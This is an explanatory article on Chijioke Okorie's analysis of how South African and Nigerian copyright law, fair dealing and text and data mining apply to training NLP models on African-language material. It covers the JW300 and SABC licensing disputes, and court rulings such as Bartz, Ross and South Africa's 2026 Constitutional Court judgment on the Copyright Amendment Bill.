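# Chijioke Okorie on copyright, text and data mining and AI training data in Africa

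## Why African language researchers ran into copyright

Chijioke Okorie is a legal scholar who studies how copyright law in Africa applies to artificial intelligence. Much of Okorie's work starts from a practical difficulty. Researchers who want computers to translate or transcribe African languages need large amounts of text and speech in those languages, and someone usually owns the copyright in it. Okorie is an associate professor in private law at the University of Pretoria and leads the Data Science Law Lab there, according to *Chijioke Okorie*, a profile by Open AIR, a research network on innovation in Africa. Okorie founded the lab in late 2022, according to the University of Pretoria's *If you don’t ask, the answer will always be no* (2024). Meta has funded some of the lab's policy work on AI, and the Mozilla Foundation has funded the design of a data licence.

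The first of the main writings on the subject was Okorie's working paper of November 2023, *Copyright, Data Mining and Developing Models for South African Natural Language Processing*, which covers only South Africa. *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* (2024), written by Okorie and Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at Pretoria, and published by the Carnegie Endowment, examines the same difficulty from the researchers' side. Two journal articles followed in 2025. One of them, Okorie's *The fair dealing/fair use landscape for artificial intelligence innovation and computational research*, extends the working paper's argument to Nigeria.

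Africa has more than 2,000 living languages, and very little of what people say or write in them exists in a form that software can learn from. In May 2020 the English Wikipedia had about six million articles. The Zulu edition had 2,219, for some 28 million speakers, and the Igbo edition had 1,487, for 27 million. Luo, with over four million speakers, had none. Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues collected these figures in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020). They attributed the gap to a cycle that is hard to break, in which people without suitable keyboards or internet access write little online, and a language with little online attracts few readers and few tools. Institutions such as state broadcasters and commercial news companies have the larger collections of African-language material, and they tend to hold the rights.

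### Where copyright enters the making of a language model

Natural language processing (NLP) means building computer systems that handle human language, such as translation or speech recognition. Okorie describes the usual steps in making an NLP model. Researchers first select their material, for instance a year of news bulletins in Sesotho. They convert it into a format that software can read, which may mean transcribing audio or stripping a web page down to its text. People or programs then label the text, marking, for example, which words are verbs or name a person. Finally, a training program extracts patterns from the labelled text that let the model do the same task on new text. Lawyers call the wider practice of copying and analysing many works by computer to extract patterns, including to train AI models, text and data mining.

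Copyright gives the owner of a work, such as an article, sound recording, film or broadcast, exclusive rights that include copying and adapting it. Anyone else needs a licence to do those things, which is the owner's permission, free or paid, on terms the owner sets. Conversion clearly falls within the owner's rights because it makes a copy, normally of the whole work.

Okorie argues that labelling a text can amount to adapting it, drawing on *Blind SA*, in which South Africa's Constitutional Court considered whether converting books into formats for blind readers is copying or adaptation. The court described adaptation as an "interpretative engagement with the text", accepted that the two would sometimes be hard to tell apart, and concluded that a proper exception should cover both. Someone who marks a word in a Setswana sentence as the name of a town has interpreted the sentence, if only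 slightly. But a tag reading "noun" conveys very little of the sentence's meaning, and a court might well refuse to call it an adaptation. The classification matters for licences because some Creative Commons licences have a "NoDerivs" clause, which forbids sharing altered versions. In *Open but Incompatible*, an audit of more than twenty families of African-language corpora, van Gassen (2026) interprets this clause as ruling out labelling and even tokenisation, the splitting of text into units that a model can process.

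A researcher without a licence has to rely on a copyright exception, a rule that lets people use a protected work in certain ways without the owner's permission. South Africa and Nigeria both have an exception called fair dealing, which covers fair uses that serve a purpose the law recognises. South Africa limits these purposes to research, private study or personal use, criticism or review, and reporting current events, and not all of them apply to every kind of work. Nigeria's Copyright Act of 2022 lists 18 purposes after the words "such as", so a court may accept others.

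Fair use, the American rule, has an open list of purposes, and judges decide each case by weighing statutory fairness factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Nigeria's Act lists the same factors, which brings its fair dealing close to fair use. South Africa's Copyright Amendment Bill would replace fair dealing with fair use, but it is not yet law.

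### JW300 and the refused licence

In 2019 Željko Agić and Ivan Vulić published JW300, a corpus (a body of text prepared for study by computer) of Jehovah's Witnesses texts in 343 languages. It was unusually useful because it matched each sentence with its translation in other languages, and translation models learn from these parallel sentences. JW300 has an average of 100,000 of them per language, according to Teresa Hackett of the library organisation Electronic Information for Libraries. More than 100 of the languages are African, and *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that the African-language editions of Wikipedia are generally much smaller.

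Masakhane, a grassroots community of African NLP researchers, quickly built on the JW300 corpus. A volunteer could download it, pick a language and train a model using the community's tutorials and free computing from Google. Okorie counts 45 models from this work, which translate from English into 32 African languages. A revised version of the paper by Nekoto and colleagues raises the figures to 46 models and 39 languages, and reports that most, but not all, of the models were trained on JW300. Sixteen of the target languages were in the lowest category in a ranking of the world's languages by available data.

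The texts were limited because their authors wrote them for missionary work. Nekoto and colleagues tested the models on other material by having them translate a survey about COVID-19 and asking speakers of each language to correct the results. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's translation matches a reference translation. The Igbo model scored about 35 on JW300 text it had not seen in training and about 12 on the survey. Nigerian Pidgin fell from 23 to 3. Yoruba rose from 39 to 86, and there were few evaluators, so the individual numbers deserve some caution, but the team concluded that JW300 scores generally overstated how good the models were. African researchers therefore had reason to want everyday language, such as news, even while they had JW300.

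They did not have it for long. As the project grew, Masakhane's members asked for legal advice from CIPIT, a research centre on intellectual property and technology law at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Melissa Omino, who heads CIPIT, recalls in *The NOODL license*, a talk of February 2025, that the researchers "thought about copyright after text data mining". She and her colleagues first looked at the copyright notice on the Jehovah's Witnesses' website and found that the organisation expressly prohibited text and data mining. CIPIT then asked for permission on Masakhane's behalf, and the organisation refused. Kathleen Siminyu, a researcher at Masakhane, called the answer "a blatant no", given after a plea and a demonstration of what the work had achieved.

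Omino also remembers how bewildered the researchers were that a company registered in Pennsylvania could own the copyright in African-language material and stop Africans from using it. The company owned its translations, not the languages themselves, but that distinction helped little when a language had hardly any other parallel text.

Masakhane stopped using JW300. According to Hackett, the models its members had already trained still exist. The case study *Masakhane* describes a heavier loss, with translation projects halted and the trained models no longer fit to deploy or share. The corpus also disappeared from OPUS, the public collection of parallel texts where many people had obtained it. Van Gassen attributes the removal to a legal audit that confirmed a breach of the website's terms of service.

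Legal uncertainty and a refusal caused all this, without a judgment against anyone. Whether Masakhane needed permission depended on where each of its members was. Hackett reports that a researcher in the United States might reasonably have relied on fair use, that Kenya's fair dealing exception was narrower, and that Ghana had no such exception. By 2020 Masakhane had more than 400 participants in at least 20 countries, so a shared corpus exposed its members to many different laws. The website's terms were a second problem, because even where an exception would have allowed the copying, the owner could argue that users had agreed by contract not to mine the site. The European Union protects research organisations against such terms, but researchers in most African countries have no clear rule that does the same.

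### The SABC and its news archive

The South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC) looked like a more promising source. It is the country's only public service broadcaster and has a statutory duty to broadcast in South Africa's languages, and its news is closer to everyday speech than religious literature is. Data Science for Social Impact, a research group that Marivate leads at the University of Pretoria, spent several years before 2023 asking for permission to use text, audio and video from the SABC News website. Okorie and Marivate report that the group was told it would first need a licensing arrangement, because models trained on the material could make money.

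At a conference in Pretoria in January 2023, a man who had been on the SABC's board when Marivate first approached the broadcaster offered an explanation. He said the SABC depended on commercial revenue for 80% of its income and got only 3% from the state. Staff would therefore wonder whether they were giving away something the broadcaster could later sell, he said, and would worry about trouble "if I give a blank cheque". He added that the SABC had also relied on a section of the Copyright Act, but he could not recall which one.

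His 3% figure may understate the public's share. *A Talking Health Chatbot in African Languages*, a case study of another project by the same Pretoria group, puts direct grants and bailouts at about 27% of the SABC's revenue in 2022/23. Bailouts are irregular, which could explain some of the difference. The explanation is believable on either figure, because the broadcaster still earns most of its revenue itself. But the argument that the public has already paid for the archive is much stronger at 27% than at 3%.

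After the conference, the group put its request in writing in April 2023. It proposed building four models from SABC content: one to sort news by topic, one to translate it between languages, one to identify the names of people, places and organisations, and one to tag parts of speech. The group asked for material in every format, including transcripts of radio and television programmes. It said it would release the resulting models and data "under a permissive licence" so that other researchers could use them.

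The SABC was willing to grant a free, non-exclusive licence that the group could not transfer or sub-license. Its condition was that it would keep its rights in the news content and also own the rights in any translations the new tools produced and any labelled datasets that looked capable of commercial use. This is one party's account of the negotiation, since Okorie gives the terms as the research group reported them. Marivate, who leads the group, has co-authored other work with Okorie.

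If the account is right, the condition would have given the SABC ownership of almost any good labelled dataset the group produced, because such datasets can be used commercially. Projects like this leave their datasets for the next team to use, but with the SABC as owner, the group could not have promised other researchers the free access that its proposal described. Okorie reads South African law as otherwise normally giving any copyright in a dataset to the people who compile and label it, even if they built it from other people's works.

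The group's second request was for the SABC's health programmes, to train a chatbot that would give medical information in African languages. After years of negotiation, it still had no definite answer. *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets* (Gordon and Madekufamba, 2026) draws on records that Okorie's lab compiled on 249 African NLP projects, and describes the copyright status and licensing terms of many of the datasets as unclear.

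### Two questions

The Pretoria group asked the owner for permission first, while Masakhane asked only after it had trained its models. Participants at the 2023 conference questioned whether researchers need permission at all to use copyrighted online content for their research, according to PIJIP, the programme at American University's law school that helped to run the event. Okorie argues that fair dealing already covers researchers at public institutions in South Africa and Nigeria. If that is correct, no licence from the SABC was needed, and the SABC had no basis for attaching a condition to one.

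The other question is whether the African language datasets that researchers make themselves should benefit only whoever can build with them first, or also the researchers who collected the data and the communities whose speech it records. After JW300, Masakhane's members turned to collecting language data directly from speakers, which is slow and expensive and usually depends on outside funders. Omino says many of those funders require the results to go into the public domain, where companies with more money and computing power can turn them into products faster than African developers can. In response, Omino and Okorie wrote the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), whose terms vary by type of user.

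## Okorie's case that public researchers need no licence

Okorie's September 2025 article argues that researchers at public research institutions in South Africa or Nigeria need no licence for material owned by a public body, typically a broadcaster. The article limits the claim to this fairly narrow situation and uses the Pretoria group's proposal to the SABC as its worked example.

Okorie concedes that the researcher needs an exception, because converting the material copies it and, on Okorie's reading of *Blind SA*, labelling it may adapt it. The risk of adaptation only slightly weakens the argument in South Africa, because section 12 of the Copyright Act of 1978, in the consolidated text on SAFLII, a free online law library, extends fair dealing with written works to adaptations and to use in another language.

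*Blind SA* is also an example of a tailor-made exception. In *Blind SA v Minister of Trade, Industry and Competition and Others*, Judge Unterhalter (2022) wrote a temporary exception into the Act for non-profit bodies that convert books for blind readers, and it covered "any intermediate steps" in the conversion. South African law has no such specific exception for people who train language models, so Okorie has to argue that their work falls under the general rule of fair dealing.

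### Research as a recognised purpose

Nigeria's Copyright Act is more flexible overall than South Africa's but stricter on research. Its list of purposes is open, but the relevant item is "non-commercial research and private study". South Africa's closed list includes research without requiring it to be non-commercial. Nigeria's earlier Act also covered "research" without that limit, according to *Nigeria amends its Copyright Act to ratify outstanding copyright treaties* (2023), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat.

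Okorie thinks the difference hardly matters for the Pretoria group, because researchers at a public university would do the work without a commercial purpose. Okorie relies on Canadian case law, under which courts consider the user's real motive.

Nigeria's *Copyright Act, 2022* (Nigerian Copyright Commission, 2023) gives Nigerian researchers two further advantages. Section 20(3) voids any contract term that restricts an act the statute permits, a protection that the copyright scholar Desmond Oriakhogba highlights in an account of the new law. If mining the Jehovah's Witnesses' website were fair dealing, the site's ban on mining could not bind a researcher whose case fell under Nigerian law. South Africa's exceptions have no matching provision. Section 20(1)(i) of the Nigerian Act allows the government, and scientific institutions it designates, to use works in the public interest if the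 use earns no revenue and does not substantially affect the work's market. Okorie does not rely on this second provision, though it might suit a designated public university.

No court in either country has decided what "research" means. The few fair dealing judgments concern other purposes. In *Moneyweb v Media24* (2016), a dispute between two financial news publishers over seven copied articles, a South African high court gave "reporting current events" its ordinary, wide meaning. In *SABC v Via Vollenhoven* (2016), film-makers had screened a documentary that the SABC commissioned and then declined to air. The court said a user's stated purpose has to be genuine and called their fair dealing defence "patently a sham". In Nigeria's *Peter Obe v Grapevine*, a Lagos court rejected a news magazine's defence because the magazine had printed photographs of the civil war without crediting the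 photographer or the book they came from.

Okorie therefore draws on Canadian case law. In *CCH v Law Society* (2004), which concerned a law library's photocopying service, Canada's Supreme Court held that research should be given a "large and liberal interpretation" and includes the work of lawyers advising clients for profit. In *SOCAN v Bell* (2012), the same court accepted that people who listen to previews of songs before buying them are doing research. If listening to previews counts as research, a university project on Setswana grammar surely does too.

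These judgments are persuasive authority, so a court may follow them but need not. Okorie cites Nigeria's Supreme Court for the view that foreign decisions have this status, and South Africa's Constitutional Court for a warning that using them "requires circumspection". Okorie's reading probably does not depend much on the Canadian judgments, because training a model at a university is research in the ordinary sense of the word. A South African court might instead hesitate because section 12 protects research by "the person using the work", which describes a team training its own models much better than a team preparing material for others.

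### The four fairness factors

The list of factors in Nigeria's Act comes at the end of the paragraph on criticism, review and news reporting, but Okorie takes it to apply to every purpose, and the words "in any particular case" support that reading. South Africa's Act has no list, but South African courts have developed similar factors and can choose among them, so Okorie applies the same four factors to both countries.

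Okorie first considers the purpose of the use and finds that it favours the researchers. They want to support languages that have few digital resources, they work in a public university, and nobody would use their machine-readable copies as a substitute for watching the news. Okorie adds that training is "transformative", an American term for putting a work to a new purpose, and cites *Bartz v Anthropic* (2025), in which authors sued an AI company for training its models on their books. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the judge compared training to an aspiring writer's reading and held it fair, but held that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not, even if the company later trained on some of them.

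The analogy with *Bartz* fits a chatbot better than the Pretoria tools. Okorie calls training transformative mainly because the system learns patterns and then generates something new, but of the four models the group proposed, only the translation model would generate new text. The group's non-commercial purpose is a safer argument on the first factor than the analogy.

Okorie also counts the planned licence in the group's favour, as a safeguard that would restrict the datasets to research. But the group had promised a "permissive" licence, which in software and data usually lets anyone use the material, including businesses. The licence would therefore be a safeguard only if the group made it stricter than its proposal suggested.

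The second factor is the nature of the work. Facts get less protection than fiction, and Okorie argues that news in African languages ought to circulate widely. The judge in *Bartz* counted this factor against the AI company because it had chosen the books for their expressive qualities. A broadcaster would find it harder to show that weather reports and election results were chosen for that reason. Okorie also argues that SABC news, though freely available online, is not really "published" for computational purposes until someone processes it. This argument is strained, and Okorie later accepts that the SABC has published the material, but the argument from facts and public benefit does not depend on it.

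The third factor, the amount taken, poses a difficulty because training usually requires copying each work in full. Okorie says that word count is the wrong test, because researchers need the whole text to tell which parts are useful, and that they do not use its expressive elements in the usual way. Okorie also suggests that the amount taken from each work is small. That is hard to reconcile with copying all of it, particularly as Okorie reads *Moneyweb* as requiring a separate look at each work. *Bartz* better supports the same result. The judge accepted the copying of entire books as reasonably necessary for training, partly because the company did not reveal the copies to the public.

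The fourth factor is the effect on the work's market. Okorie argues that a set of labelled sentences does not compete with a news programme, and that tools for African languages further the broadcaster's mandate. The market for licences is a harder issue, because a broadcaster might sell access to its archive for AI training and would lose a sale if that use were free. Okorie accepts that such a market could exist but says that a public broadcaster should not exploit it "to the detriment of research, transformation and decolonisation". Okorie adds that even if the SABC offered language-processing services, its mandate would prevent it from charging the public for them.

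That is an argument about how a public broadcaster ought to behave. Under Nigeria's fourth factor, a court would consider the effect of the use on the work's "potential market or value", and the owner's public mission does not determine that effect. A duty to broadcast to the public does not obviously include a duty to supply developers with free copies, and the SABC earns most of its income commercially. The argument also would not help researchers against a private owner such as a newspaper group or the Jehovah's Witnesses.

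The two American cases Okorie cites differ on whether lost licence fees for AI training count as market harm. The judge in *Bartz* refused to count them. In *Thomson Reuters v Ross*, a dispute over a legal search tool, the trial court counted them. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), a law firm's note on the ruling, reports that Ross lost on this point partly because it had not shown that no potential market for training data existed. A South African or Nigerian court that followed *Ross* could ask the researchers for the same proof, and the SABC's offer of a free licence would be useful evidence for them.

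Okorie ranks purpose as the most important factor for language research, followed closely by market effect, then the nature of the work, and finally the amount taken. A strongly transformative purpose can make up for copying whole works, but serious market harm can defeat the defence by itself. Okorie draws support from Judge Bibas's 2025 trial ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, which gave the most weight to purpose and market effect.

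South African and Nigerian courts can add their own factors. One that Okorie takes from *CCH* is whether the user had an alternative. Okorie says that too little suitable material in South African languages is free of copyright, and that scraping and labelling existing text is the only practical way to do the research. But Okorie also mentions projects that collect speech from volunteers or pay people to contribute it. A broadcaster could cite these projects as alternatives, and the researchers would have to answer that collecting speech this way is too slow and expensive to be a real substitute.

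### The appeal in *Ross*

Okorie wrote before the appeal in *Ross*. On 29 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling that Ross's use was not fair. Ross had trained its search tool on about 25,000 memos. Contractors wrote the memos with the help of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors add to judgments on its Westlaw service. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had copied Thomson Reuters's material to build a direct competitor to Westlaw, and advertised its tool by comparing the two.

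The decision supports Okorie's view that market substitution can defeat a fair use defence, but it complicates another part of the argument. Okorie separates training from the model's output and suggests that courts may be more receptive to the training. The Third Circuit did not judge the two separately. In the passages quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the judge described training as "an intermediate step", considered what Ross wanted the trained program for, and on that basis found the use "minimally transformative at best". A court in Pretoria that took the same approach would consider what the SABC models were for.

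Ross's tool retrieved passages from existing judgments and was not generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court emphasised this, and that copyright lawyers expect others to test the reasoning soon in pending AI cases. The distinction may reassure chatbot makers, but a news classifier or a part-of-speech tagger is technically closer to Ross's search tool than to Anthropic's chatbot. The Pretoria group differs from Ross because it is a university team with nothing to sell, so its case depends heavily on staying non-commercial.

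### Recordings, published datasets and automated news

The clearest gap in Okorie's argument concerns films and sound recordings. Section 12 of South Africa's Copyright Act allows fair dealing with written works for research, and section 18 extends this to broadcasts. Sections 16 and 17, which cover films and sound recordings, include the exceptions for criticism, review and news reporting but not the one for research. The Pretoria group had asked for audio and video as well as text. Okorie describes these differences in the Act but does not return to them before concluding that the whole proposal qualifies as research.

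South African law permits the use of broadcasts for research, but this may not cover the audio and video on the SABC News website. Okorie classifies them as sound recordings and films, and a recording keeps its own copyright when someone broadcasts it. All four proposed models work on text, so scripts, articles and transcripts would be enough for them. But making the transcripts with software generally requires a copy of the audio file, and speech recognition needs the recordings themselves. On the law's present wording, Okorie's case in South Africa therefore holds for text but is doubtful for sound and video. Nigeria does not have this problem, because section 20 applies to the rights in every kind of work the SABC's Nigerian counterparts would hold.

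A second difficulty arises after training, because the group wanted to release its labelled data for other researchers. A labelled dataset normally contains the original sentences with tags attached, so anyone who downloads it gets a copy of the news text. Okorie's finding on the third factor covers only "training copies", and the cases behind it concerned restricted copying. Okorie notes that the Canadian court in *SOCAN* gave weight to the copies being temporary, and the judge in *Bartz* to the public never having seen them. In South Africa, the phrase about research by "the person using the work" adds to the difficulty.

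Okorie's partial reply is that the researchers could own their dataset, because under both statutes a new work can have its own copyright even if making it infringed someone else's. But owning the selection and the labels would not entitle them to distribute the SABC's sentences. Okorie's better answers are that the dataset does not replace the news and that its licence would confine it to research. Those could persuade a Nigerian court, since section 20 covers any of the owner's exclusive rights if the dealing is fair. In South Africa it would be safer to publish the trained models, or the labels with links to the original articles, and keep the text within the team.

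The third difficulty is that the group's own proposal described using the technology "to automate the production of news" and helping organisations produce more content in less time. Okorie quotes part of this passage as evidence that the research would not harm the SABC, because the researchers would work in a setting "where the copyright owner does not operate". But the SABC's business is producing news, and it could lose part of its audience to a rival newsroom that used models trained on the SABC's own archive to produce Zulu bulletins more cheaply. After the *Ross* appeal, a court might well treat that as the relevant use.

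Okorie acknowledges elsewhere in the article that models able to produce content at speed and scale could dilute the market for the originals and undermine the defence. Nothing suggests that the Pretoria group meant to compete with anyone. It wanted to help people find articles, and suggested that news organisations, which might include the SABC, could use the results to improve their own content. A competitor could also use the results if the licence were permissive.

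### Okorie's duties for researchers

Okorie ends by asking researchers who rely on fair dealing to do three things in return. One is to name the source of their training data. Neither statute requires this of fair dealing for research, although both require it for some other purposes. *Peter Obe* shows how strictly a court may enforce such a requirement. For the SABC material, the group would identify the SABC News website as the source and link to it.

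Okorie also says researchers should release their datasets and trained models under licences that allow only non-commercial research. This is presented as good practice, but the argument depends on it at nearly every weak point. The restriction supports the claim that the purpose is research, gives some protection to a published dataset, and stops a competing newsroom from using the tools. It would also require the Pretoria group to give up the permissive licence it had in mind.

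Finally, researchers should tell users how accurate their datasets and models are, and how far others may reuse the underlying data. Masakhane's JW300 scores generally overstated how good its models were, which shows why users need a warning about accuracy.

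## Where others disagree: commercial training and the need for new law

Okorie's argument covers public, non-commercial research, and most of the disagreement is about what it leaves out. It offers little to a company in Lagos that wants to sell a Yoruba transcription service. Okorie thinks commercial research in Nigeria would probably fail before a court considered fairness, because the Act mentions only "non-commercial research". South African law has no such limit, and Canada's Supreme Court treated the commercial motive as a matter of fairness in *SOCAN v Bell*. A Johannesburg startup could therefore claim to be doing research and then argue that its use was fair, though with a weaker case than a university's. Miggels (2025) thinks it is still unclear whether AI training in South Africa is fair dealing or infringement.

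The Lagos company could also argue that, because Nigeria's list of purposes is open, commercial training is a new purpose, without calling it "research". But a judge who accepted this would be allowing commercial research under another name, which would leave the Act's restriction with almost no effect.

### A special exception for Nigeria

In *Copyright in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Morris Odeh (2025) thinks the Act is too restrictive for AI training and works against the government's AI plans. Nigeria has set up a National Centre for AI and Robotics and adopted several AI policies. Yet developers who copy protected works can rely only on fair dealing and an exception for transient or incidental copies made for limited technological purposes.

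Neither the exception for transient copies nor fair dealing suits a developer well. A training set is rarely transient, because the developer stores it, cleans it and reuses it for the next version of the model. Fair dealing might cover the copying, but the developer would learn this only from a judge, after spending the money. A large foreign company can bear that risk more easily than a Nigerian startup, which is perhaps the best reason for a clearer rule.

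Odeh proposes a separate text and data mining exception that would allow training on protected works within set limits, and draws on the laws of Singapore, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union. These laws differ most on commercial use. Japan and Singapore let companies mine works for profit, while the United Kingdom's exception covers only non-commercial research. The European Union lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, and gives research organisations a right to mine that owners cannot override.

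Any new exception has to pass the three-step test, which comes from Article 9(2) of the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, and recurs in several later treaties. The exception must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work (the ways owners ordinarily earn money from it), and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests.

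Odeh's exception would meet the first requirement by specifying who may rely on it and what kinds of copying they may do. It would meet the other two by covering only copies that stay inside the developer's system and serve a transformative purpose. Nobody could use it to sell or circulate the works themselves, so the traditional ways of exploiting them would remain with their owners.

The word "traditional" is the argument's weak point, because some news publishers now sell licences for AI training, and as these sales become more common, owners can more easily call them normal exploitation. An exception limited to universities would largely avoid this objection, but on Okorie's reading it would mainly confirm what fair dealing already allows. An exception that included companies would change much more and be harder to defend under the second step.

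In the consultation on Nigeria's copyright bill, Flynn and Kawooya, of PIJIP's project on the right to research, supported an open fair dealing exception for "research", partly because text and data mining needs flexible law. An open rule can cover techniques the legislature did not foresee. It gives less certainty than Odeh's rule, but a detailed list of permitted miners might lead a court to infer that the legislature meant to exclude everyone else. The final Act did not go as far on research as Flynn and Kawooya wanted.

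The Nigerian law firm Templars gives businesses more cautious advice. *Is Fair Dealing protection enough for Gen-AI related infringement claims?*, which it published in September 2024, warns that training without permission is likely to lead to liability and tells developers to obtain licences where they need them. The firm adds that a model's output might infringe the separate right of adaptation. Its analysis also offers developers some support. No Nigerian court had then considered fair dealing for generative AI, and Templars suggests that the courts might take guidance from *Authors Guild v Google*, in which American judges allowed Google to scan millions of library books for a search service. The firm does not discuss whether "such as" leaves room for unlisted purposes.

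Suppose the Lagos startup wants to train its transcription service on programmes a private radio station has put online. If it follows Templars' advice, it will buy a licence, record its own speakers or keep to material out of copyright. On Okorie's reading, it is in much the same position. If a university followed Okorie's recommendation to release its model for non-commercial research only, the startup could not use that model either.

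An exception like Odeh's would let the startup copy the programmes and train on them, if the final text covered companies. The startup still could not publish the recordings as a dataset. Under an exception for all research, of the kind Flynn and Kawooya supported, it could copy and train on the programmes and argue that its use was fair, though the station's sales of similar licences would weaken that argument. None of these rules would make the station hand over programmes it had never put online. An exception protects people who copy what they can already access, and many broadcasters keep their best material in private archives.

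### The Constitutional Court's judgment of June 2026

In South Africa the argument about new law has centred on the Copyright Amendment Bill. It first went out for public comment in July 2015, according to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Ex parte President of the Republic of South Africa* (2026). Parliament passed it in March 2019, but President Cyril Ramaphosa sent it back in June 2020 because he doubted it was constitutional. When Parliament returned a revised version in 2024, he asked the court to decide. One of his main objections was that the new exceptions might breach section 25(1) of the Constitution, which forbids arbitrary deprivation of property.

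On 26 June 2026, the Constitutional Court of South Africa upheld section 12A, the fair use clause, as "constitutional within the scope of the President's referral". According to the court's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026), an explanatory note that does not bind the court, the majority found that the fair use standard is not vague and that what it takes from copyright owners is limited and justified. The court also upheld exceptions for quotation, translation, personal use, temporary copies, and libraries and archives.

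South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down subsections 12D(1) to (5) of the Copyright Amendment Bill, which would have let educational institutions copy works, including whole textbooks, for teaching. Justice Mhlantla, writing for eight of the nine judges, found that these rules went further than the right to education required and shifted the state's duty to pay for textbooks onto authors and publishers. They also failed the three-step test. According to *Constitutional Court Judgement on the Copyright Amendment Bill in South Africa* (2026), an analysis on the copyright research site infojustice, the majority also faulted the drafting for not properly defining "commercial purposes" or specifying which institutions qualified.

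Nigerian courts need not follow this ruling, but anyone drafting Odeh's exception could learn from it. A clause that let "AI developers" copy works for "research" without defining either term would have the same fault.

Justice Majiedt dissented only on the textbook rules. He thought that the treaty article on teaching should govern them, not the general three-step test, and that nobody could fairly judge an exception before it had been in use. He reasoned that how much people copy, whether licences are available and how much owners lose are questions of fact that courts should answer in real disputes. The same questions would arise in a case about AI training.

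The court did not decide whether the Bill's royalty provisions, sections 6A, 7A and 8A, are constitutional. The President had told the court that they might apply retrospectively by implication, but the Constitution requires him to raise such an objection with Parliament first, and he had not done so. The court therefore declared this part of his referral incompetent.

### Why the Bill is still not law

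The President cannot sign a bill with unconstitutional provisions, or sign only part of it. Parliament must first correct the defect, according to *Constitutional Court Delivers Landmark but Incomplete Copyright Ruling* (2026) by Adams & Adams, a law firm that represented one of the parties admitted to advise the court. The music rights organisation SAMRO (2026) told its members that the judgment does not change the current law. Researchers and companies in South Africa therefore still work under the Copyright Act of 1978 and its fair dealing provisions.

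André Myburgh, a retired copyright attorney and critic of the Bill, says Parliament could delete the five subsections, rewrite them, or abandon the whole Bill (interview with Naomi Meyer, *Amendment of the amendment of the Copyright Amendment Bill?*, 2026). He expects the Bill to go before the trade and industry committee for a fourth time. He adds that the only other national bill to fail in a similar process, in 1999–2000, was rejected or withdrawn.

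By 20 October 2026 even the first of these steps was uncertain. Broughton (2026), in *Blind SA Takes Minister to Court Over Access to World Libraries*, reported that Blind SA, which brought the earlier case on books for blind readers, was still waiting for the trade minister, Parks Tau, to decide what to table and when. Blind SA wants the Bill back in Parliament with only the five subsections removed.

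It wants the Bill in force quickly partly because the minister says South Africa cannot join the Marrakesh Treaty until then. The treaty would give blind readers access to large foreign digital libraries. Blind SA disputes the minister's claim and has taken him to court.

Adams & Adams wants Parliament to hold the Bill back from signature until there has been an independent study of its economic effects and a fresh look at generative AI. The firm notes that neither the present Act nor the Bill has a text and data mining exception. Reviewing the Bill again could give developers the clear rule that Odeh wants for Nigeria. But it would also reopen a bill that has taken more than ten years, and Research ICT Africa's *Clarifying copyright to enable AI research in Africa* warns that legal uncertainty about training will hamper AI development on the continent. Parliament could avoid choosing between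 speed and a clear rule on AI by passing the repaired Bill now and dealing with AI in a separate one.

### Does fair use cover commercial AI training?

Before the judgment, some opponents of the Bill thought fair use would suit large technology companies. The Mail & Guardian opinion piece *AI muddies the copyright issue* (2025) said that the Bill's "most troubling provisions" would help those companies train AI on protected works. Adams & Adams now argues that the judgment prevents this use of the fair use clause.

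Adams & Adams relies on two points in the majority's reasoning. Section 12A permits fair use for purposes "such as" research, criticism and education, and the firm says the court held that these words do not cover every possible use. The section also requires courts to consider a use's substitution effect, meaning how far it would replace the original in the market. The firm says the court treated this as a mandatory limit on fair use. It adds that both readings are binding because the court relied on them in finding the section constitutional.

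The order places neither condition on section 12A, and the court's summary mentions neither, so the firm's case depends on the majority's reasoning being necessary to the result. Myburgh also thinks the exceptions are constitutional only if courts read them narrowly, though he finds the analysis of fair use unconvincing. This gives the firm's account some support, but he and the firm both come from the side that wanted fair use limited.

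Even if Adams & Adams is right, its conclusion is narrower than it first appears. The firm rules out mass copying for commercial systems whose outputs "directly compete with, and substitute for, the source works". That would include a chatbot that writes Zulu news bulletins from a newspaper's archive. It would not include a spelling checker or a tool for sorting legal documents trained on the same archive, because neither replaces the news. The firm's other argument, that commercial training does not share the attributes of the educational and research purposes named in the clause, might still rule out copying for those tools.

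The substitution factor in section 12A could even help developers because, unlike the American market factor, it leaves out the work's value. According to Myburgh, an American expert gave evidence that this omission would make the exception wider than its American model. *Fair use versus fair dealing*, an earlier paper critical of the Bill, reached a similar view and saw "huge negative implications" for copyright owners. For example, a spelling checker trained on a newspaper without a licence does not replace the newspaper, so a court could decide that the lost licence fee falls outside the factor.

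The same paper objects to another phrase in section 12A, which requires courts to consider whether the use has a different purpose from the original. This test helps anyone who trains a model on works written to inform or entertain people. Myburgh says the majority did not discuss it, so developers can still argue it later.

Supporters of fair use read the judgment quite differently. According to the infojustice analysis, the majority preferred an adaptable rule to the current closed list and warned that overly exclusive copyright can hinder knowledge production and innovation. The law firm ENSafrica likewise describes section 12A as moving towards an open-ended test that courts apply case by case. Spoor & Fisher, another firm, reports that the shortage of South African precedent did not trouble the court, since fair dealing also has few precedents, and that the court trusted judges to develop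 the new rule.

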